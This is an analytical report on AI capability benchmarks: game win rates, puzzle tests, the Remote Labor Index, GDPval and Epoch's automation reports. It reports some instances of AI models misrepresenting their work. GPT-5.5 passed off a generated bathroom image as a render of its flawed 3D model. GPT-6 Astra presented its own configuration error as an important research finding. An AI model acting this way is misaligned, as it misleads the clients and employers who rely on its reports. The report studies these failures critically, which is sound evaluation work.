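Ou and Chen (2026) found in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that, in six months, the best models went from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 98%.

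Base difficulty is therefore saturated, but the game has harder settings, so a test maker can raise the difficulty without writing new material or changing the scoring or software. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra won 17%, while the other models won almost none. The three-point gap between Sol and Astra is too small to rank them, because it would take about 1,300 runs by each model to show that a gap of that size wasn't luck.

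The original game is nearly ten years old, and models' training data include a great deal about it. To check whether that explains their success, Epoch also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, although Mantell and Stewart note that this setting is easier than the original's. Top human players win an estimated 95% of runs on the sequel and 85% on the original, where Astra won 17%. Astra therefore came closer to their level on the sequel, so prior knowledge of the original can't be the main reason for its results. The test is imperfect because some recent models' training data run to June 2026 and may include advice on the sequel.

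Another study, covered by Fujiwara (2026) in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, tested recent models on the original game's hardest setting. The models struggled in the later stages because they had played too safely. A player who avoids dangerous early fights misses the rewards for winning them and meets the last enemies with a weak deck, so a test that stopped after an hour would not reveal the mistake.

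### Does a team of agents do better?

Human teams are good at puzzle hunts partly because one member may recognise an opera plot and another a baseball statistic. A single frontier model can already answer many questions about both subjects, so extra copies mainly add extra attempts. If one agent has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of four independent agents will solve it 59% of the time. But if all four always make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same picture, the chance stays at 20%. The group also has to recognise which of its four answers is right.

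EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld test one model at a time, even though people usually solve their puzzles in groups. Epoch AI also tests teams of agents on Earthborne Rangers, because single agents kept repeating the same strategies. A head agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game, and exchange messages with them. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all the practice games are over. Epoch reports the team results separately from its public leaderboard, which covers only agents working alone.

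To find out whether cooperation itself helps, a tester should also run four agents that have the same total budget but can't communicate. If the connected team does no better, the benefit came from the extra attempts. The budgets have to match because a system like ProofCouncil, which beat plain Astra on First Proof, may cost far more to run.

To measure how much a model adds to a team that already has expert solvers, organisers of a live puzzle hunt could randomly allow half the teams to use it and compare how many puzzles the two groups solve. The model's score when working alone does not measure this.

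### Leaks, pictures and slow answers

Puzzle-hunt organisers usually publish full solutions afterwards, so an old puzzle is a fair test only of a model that hasn't seen its solution and can't look it up. Testers can avoid this problem by running every model during a new hunt, before the solutions appear. The MIT Mystery Hunt provides a new set of puzzles each January.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gets new puzzles more often by drawing on a public puzzle forum, where the person who sets a puzzle also confirms the right answer. It has 23,777 puzzles, including 254 posted after six of its nine tested models finished training. Because that recent set is small, two models that score around 50% on it need to be about nine points apart for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

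About a third of the puzzles include images. In a trial with 100 of them, withholding the images cut accuracy by 24 to 35 percentage points. A low score on picture puzzles may therefore reflect trouble reading the images as much as poor reasoning. EnigmaEval's transcripts only partly solve this, since a painting like those in *Masquerade* can't be described in text without giving away what matters in it.

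*Puzzling-Bench* also warns about runs that time out. Suppose a slow model finishes 60 of 100 puzzles within the time limit and solves 40 of them. If the tester leaves out the unfinished puzzles, which are probably the hardest, the model appears to score 67%. Counting the unfinished puzzles as failures gives 40%.

Puzzle hunt results also depend on knowledge of a particular language and culture, because most well-known hunts rely on English wordplay and references to American or British life. A model trained mainly on Chinese text could reason well and still miss a pun on a television show. Translating a puzzle usually destroys the clue, but test makers can have native speakers write comparable puzzles in several languages.

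### What skill at games predicts

Winning at a game doesn't require a general ability to plan. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs of Slay the Spire at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters, after training from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month. *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that another program, AlphaDefect, wins 80% of runs at the sequel's Ascension 10 setting after learning from 14.2 billion decisions.

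| Game, at a top difficulty setting | Best general model in Epoch's tests | Top human players, estimated | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 20% | 85% | 90% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% | 80% |

The conditions differ, so the table can't rank the players precisely, but it shows that a program with no other skill can beat the best general models by a wide margin. Amber Eye played 13.8 million games to reach that level, which would take a person nearly 1,600 years of one-hour games without a break.

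A developer could train a general model on the same kind of practice, which would raise its score but might not improve its ability to learn an unfamiliar job. Improvement over ten games of Earthborne Rangers is therefore more useful evidence of general ability than a high win rate in Slay the Spire, provided developers haven't trained on Earthborne Rangers too.

Mantell and Stewart suggest that models that do well at Slay the Spire may be better suited to computer-based work, because both involve operating a screen for long periods. This is plausible but needs checking against actual office tasks. Epoch AI already plots each model's Earthborne Rangers score against its overall capability index. If models that score above the trend line also learned new jobs faster than their general ability predicted, the game would measure something useful to employers. Otherwise, the game score would give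 employers little information beyond the index.

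## Measuring the share of paid work that AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do paid work, using 240 freelance projects that clients have already paid people to do, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. A project passes if evaluators judge that the client would have accepted the AI's work. The best automation rate, or share of projects that pass, was 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in summer 2026.

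Other tests of paid work have given very different results. In February 2026, when the best automation rate was about 4%, the top model on OpenAI's GDPval matched or beat professionals on 74% of tasks. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements for tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but none could reliably meet the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests use different tasks and measures of success.

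### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues built and scored the index in five steps:

1. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test. Local photography needs someone on site, for example, and search engine optimisation takes time to show results. That left 43 categories.
2. They advertised for freelancers in each category and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere, such as digital work that the team found online and got permission to use.
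3. Reviewers cut 550 initial projects to a final set of 240 in 23 categories. They removed those that required conversations with other people, for instance. Each remaining project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.
4. An agent gets the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the judges can open.
5. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. They decide whether it is worse and a reasonable client would reject it, as good and acceptable, or better. The last two verdicts count towards the automation rate.

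The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours on a project and an average of 28.9, with some projects taking more than 100. The median price was $200, and the whole set cost $143,991.

Judges now assess each project as a whole and write down their reasons, because in early trials a design could satisfy every item on a detailed checklist and still look unprofessional. They agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but that figure dates from when nearly all the AI work was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At a 15.8% acceptance rate, random judges would agree only 73% of the time, so 94% agreement on Fable 5's work would be much stronger evidence of consistent judging.

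Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the projects, because the team keeps the other 230 private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in its reviews.

#### Counting dollars

The index also has a measure of savings, called autoflation. It assumes that a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project, whether human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable methods / total cost using only people)

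Suppose people would charge $200, $600 and $1,200 for three projects, and an agent can complete only the first, for $50. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls only from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5%.

This formula leaves out the cost of failures. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects the agent can do might also spend $50 on each of the two failed attempts before hiring a person. The total would then be $1,950, a saving of $50, or 2.5%. Paying someone to check the agent's work could easily use that up.

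### Why the AI's ring failed

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted a version with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The freelancer received a table of specifications with a reference photo and had to produce a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety. But the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, and the ring wasn't good enough to deliver as finished work.

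GPT-5.5's failure on another project was easier to miss. The project required a floor plan of a home and realistic images of its redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client who opened the file would have seen that the picture wasn't made from the 3D model.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

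Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, so the rates apparently include the 10 public projects. The 95% intervals below assume that the projects are a random sample of similar work.

| Agent or model | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
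| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error, so it is too small to rank them.

An early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, which corresponds to 35 successes. The model must have completed 3 of the remaining 22 to reach 38 of 240, or 15.8%. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model got worse.

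Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released several GPT-6 models. The best current model would probably score above 15.8%, but anyone quoting a figure should check the leaderboard and give its date.

#### How much of the rise came from the model?

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of tests of paid work, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Popular programs such as Photoshop didn't run on the agents' Linux desktops, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives.

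By summer 2026 the conditions were far more generous. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when a project needed it, a powerful graphics chip. They ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with an added ability to control the screen. The Center for AI Safety also gave each agent a critic, a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for revision until it passed or the budget ran out. The center found that the critic improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

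The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best evidence that the models themselves improved, because both ran under the summer conditions. The only remaining difference was the budget, which was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. The larger budget probably explains little of the gap, because Fable 5 costs more per token and the testers set both limits high enough for most projects to finish.

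It is harder to say how much the conditions contributed to the rise from 2.5%. Brand and Burnham note that the longer time limit and additional software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, which suggests that these two changes weren't enough to produce a large jump. The critic came later. Running Opus 4.6 under the summer conditions would help separate the effect of the conditions from that of the model. At $50 per project, this would cost at most $12,000, plus the judges' time.

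The same limits cap the cost of Fable 5's successes. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results. The average project cost the original client $600. The actual total was presumably lower, but the comparison shows why a client would want to know which projects an agent can do before starting it on all of them.

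### Why an AI judge passed too much work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tested it against people. The judge was an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. The developers adjusted its pass threshold on four older agents until its overall pass rate matched the human judges' 3.3%. Then they used it on two models it hadn't seen:

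| Model | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

People accepted GPT-5.5's work on 15 projects, while the AI judge accepted it on 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the judge also accepted 28 that people had rejected, or at least 65% of the work it passed. For Opus 4.8, the figure was at least 56%.

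The AI judge still ranked the models much as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and it put both new models well above the older ones. A developer could use such a judge to see whether a new version has improved, but its estimate of how much work AI can do would be two or three times too high.

The calibration method explains part of the failure. Matching an overall pass rate of 3.3% ensures the judge accepts the right number of projects, but it may accept the wrong ones. Most of the older agents' work was also easy to reject. Newer models produce far more work that looks professional but has a hidden fault, so a threshold that suited the older work may now be too lenient.

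The judge also has much the same weaknesses as the models it grades. To catch GPT-5.5's false bathroom picture, it has to open the 3D project and examine the geometry, and agents are still poor at operating such software. The judge may also have poor taste, since Hong found in Epoch AI's November tests that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval did better, but the Center reports that it still agreed with expert graders about five percentage points less often than those graders agreed with one another.

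An AI judge can still reduce how much people have to review, as it can with research answers. For Opus 4.8, people would check the 45 accepted projects and perhaps 50 of the 195 rejected ones, for a total of 95 instead of 240.

### Longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizon depends on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professionals had worked on them, it found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as working time increased.

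Models still can't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time. They can finish other jobs that take people hours, including some digital art and programming, in minutes. When a test combines such different work, a model's success depends more on the type of project than on its length.

A time horizon is therefore meaningless for this benchmark. If a model succeeds on about 16% of projects whether they take three hours or sixty, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any project length. The Center continues to report the automation rate instead.

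The evidence for a flat relationship isn't very precise. With four groups of 60 projects each, Fable 5's success rate in each group would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, which could hide a gentle decline. The freelancers also reported their own working times, although Brand and Burnham point out that these correlate well with what the freelancers earned. Longer projects might still be harder within one field, and the Center itself says that this usual assumption holds for programming, the main subject of METR's tasks.

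A job's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Employers would learn more by testing AI on a few past jobs of the same type.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents, cover office work that rarely appears in the Remote Labor Index. The scores in this comparison by Brand and Burnham are from February 2026, before Fable 5 and the GPT-6 models.

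| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with an expert's work | An AI model checks it against a list of facts |
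| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. The model gets a price list and has to find the standards online. Experts then compare its spreadsheet with a professional's and either choose the one they prefer or declare a tie.

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%. A version of GPT-5.2 with a very high reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%, for 71%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the scores to 67% and 60.5%, which widens the gap between the models from 3 points to 6.5. Test makers should publish wins and ties separately so that readers can see this difference.

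A score of 74% also doesn't mean that 74% of the work was good enough to use, because the expert's version may have been poor, or both may have needed corrections. A second human expert wouldn't score 100% either. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57% by OpenAI's method, which adds wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore scored well above what an expert's equal would score on these tasks.

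The Remote Labor Index has the same kind of ceiling. If a second competent freelancer redid a project, judges wouldn't always rate the result as good as the original, so even a model as good as the average professional might score well below 100%. A test maker could estimate the ceiling by hiring new freelancers to redo 30 of the projects for about $18,000.

APEX-Agents puts more weight on finding the right information. In one task, the model has to calculate how a company's conversion into a property investment trust would affect payments to its shareholders. The relevant documents are stored among duplicates, half-finished work and material on unrelated companies. Real offices have similar clutter, but APEX-Agents added this clutter deliberately and also used language models to make the tasks harder. A low score may therefore overstate how often models would fail at ordinary work.

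#### What these tests leave out

Brand and Burnham point out that all three tests lack several features of real work. The model gets one prompt and submits one result, while a person would ask questions, show a draft and respond to comments. The model also doesn't have to consider a company's policies or the rest of its business. The test makers removed private information from the material, which may have made it simpler.

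The software around the models may have lowered some scores on APEX-Agents, which supplied 79 tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary Python libraries that a model could have used directly. By contrast, some GDPval tasks have become easier over time. About 5% require a forecast of a period that is now in the past, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

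GDPval drew its occupations from the industries that contribute most to the American economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake, arguing that AI's effects are very unevenly distributed and that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

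The selection makes sense for comparing expensive models, but it can't show what share of paid work AI can do because it leaves out much of that work by design. It also averages 19 tasks per field, which is too few to give a precise score for any one field.

### Testing AI on Epoch's own jobs

An organisation can avoid the problem of choosing a representative sample by testing models on its own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, describes trying in February 2026 to get AI agents to do three tasks that people at the organisation had done. The agents failed all three.

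Epoch expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

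*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In a new round that Epoch AI published on 17 November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Astra and Fable, the two leaders, were 17 points apart, although they are roughly level on Epoch's general capability index.

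#### How 65% can mean no finished tasks

Each task has a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the model meets. If every task had 20 requirements, a model that met 13 of them on each of the 11 tasks would score 65% without completing any task.

Finishing a task is much harder than meeting most of its requirements. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would finish the task only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would finish 36% of the time, and at 99%, it would finish 82% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how the average share of requirements a model meets could rise for a long time before the model finished many tasks.

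A model could average 65% by getting each of the 11 tasks about two-thirds right, or by doing seven perfectly and almost nothing on the other four. Only the second model could take over any of the tasks. Both the average score and the number of tasks completed therefore belong in the results, preferably with a score for each task.

#### What each number says about automation

The average score suggests how useful a model's work might be as a draft. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. If checking the draft takes two hours and completing it takes five, the employee saves three hours. But if the errors are so hard to find that checking takes six hours, using the draft takes an hour longer than starting from scratch.

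GPT-6 Astra made one of these expensive mistakes in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who read only the report might have believed the finding. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake in a graphic design task, where it put far too much information into one chart.

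The missing requirements may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. Meeting 65% of the requirements therefore doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work, or that AI is 65% of the way to replacing an employee.

The number of tasks that models finish shows whether anyone can stop doing the work, but Epoch's count understates the models' progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test maker removes every task that models learn to do, the count will stay at zero however much the models improve. It would be better to keep the chart task and report one success out of 12.

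Eleven is also a very small number of tasks. Even if they were a random sample of Epoch's work, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 28%. That range includes Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Objections to the automation rate

#### The projects are too self-contained

A complete brief makes a project easier, because working out what the client wants is often a large part of the job, but allowing only one submission makes it harder. A real client could tell the agent that the ring's prongs looked wrong and get a new version the same day. The critic agent gives some of this feedback, but it can't reflect the client's taste. The automation rate could therefore be higher or lower than it would be if a client worked with the agent, and a test maker would have to let judges request a revision to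 find out.

The 15.8% figure also describes only these 240 projects, so it should not be read as the share of all remote work that AI can do. The sample covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and favours work that a judge can see or hear. The number of projects in each category depended on what freelancers supplied and what passed the review, not on how much clients spend.

#### The sample gets old

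Freelancers finished these projects by 2025, and clients will change what they hire people to do as AI improves. Suppose AI can complete 16 of every 100 projects on a marketplace, and clients stop hiring people for those 16. The same model would still score 16% on the old sample, but it would score zero on a new sample drawn from the remaining 84. Both scores would be correct, because the old sample measures how much of the 2025 market AI can do, while the new one measures how much it can do of the work people are still hired for.

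A test maker can keep the old set of work samples to measure the trend and buy a new set every year. At $41 each, 550 samples cost only about $22,550, though cleaning the projects and paying the judges probably costs more. Brand and Burnham worry that such low pay may give freelancers little reason to supply every detail.

#### Nearly finished work counts for nothing

Fable 5's ring got no more credit than an empty folder would have. This scoring is right for a client who wants finished work without doing any themselves, but it hides progress that matters to a jeweller who could fix the prongs in ten minutes.

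The index partly addresses this with a second score, based on the Elo system that ranks chess players. Judges compare two AI agents' work on the same project and decide which is closer to success. The human standard is fixed at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being judged closer. This score can rise while the automation rate stays near zero, but it doesn't show how much help the work still needs. To measure that, judges could estimate how many hours a professional would take to make each rejected project acceptable.

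The automation rate also counts every project equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. If Fable 5's 38 successes had all been at the median price of $200, they would have been worth $7,600, or about 5% of the total value of all projects. They probably included more expensive projects, because success didn't fall as working time rose and longer projects usually cost more. Publishing the dollar value of the successes alongside the automation rate would show their actual share.

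#### Finishing a project isn't the same as replacing a worker

Freelancers also have to find clients, agree on a price, deal with changes of plan and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Brand and Burnham think that even AI systems with very high scores on these tests would change jobs more than eliminate them. They expect a shift like the one in programming, where people spend less time writing code and more time planning, instructing agents and checking the results.

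Their prediction is plausible for employees with many different duties, but it is less reassuring for freelancers who sell one kind of finished product. If a client can get an acceptable animation from an agent, the animator loses that sale, even though the agent can't do all of the animator's other work.

An employer can repeat the test on its own past jobs to estimate how much of its staff's work AI can do. A design studio could take 50 jobs from last year, give an agent the original briefs, and ask colleagues to judge the results without knowing which ones AI made. If the agent succeeded on 8 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 8% to 29%. That range is too wide to predict how many designers the studio will need, but the results would show which kinds of job to try giving to AI first.
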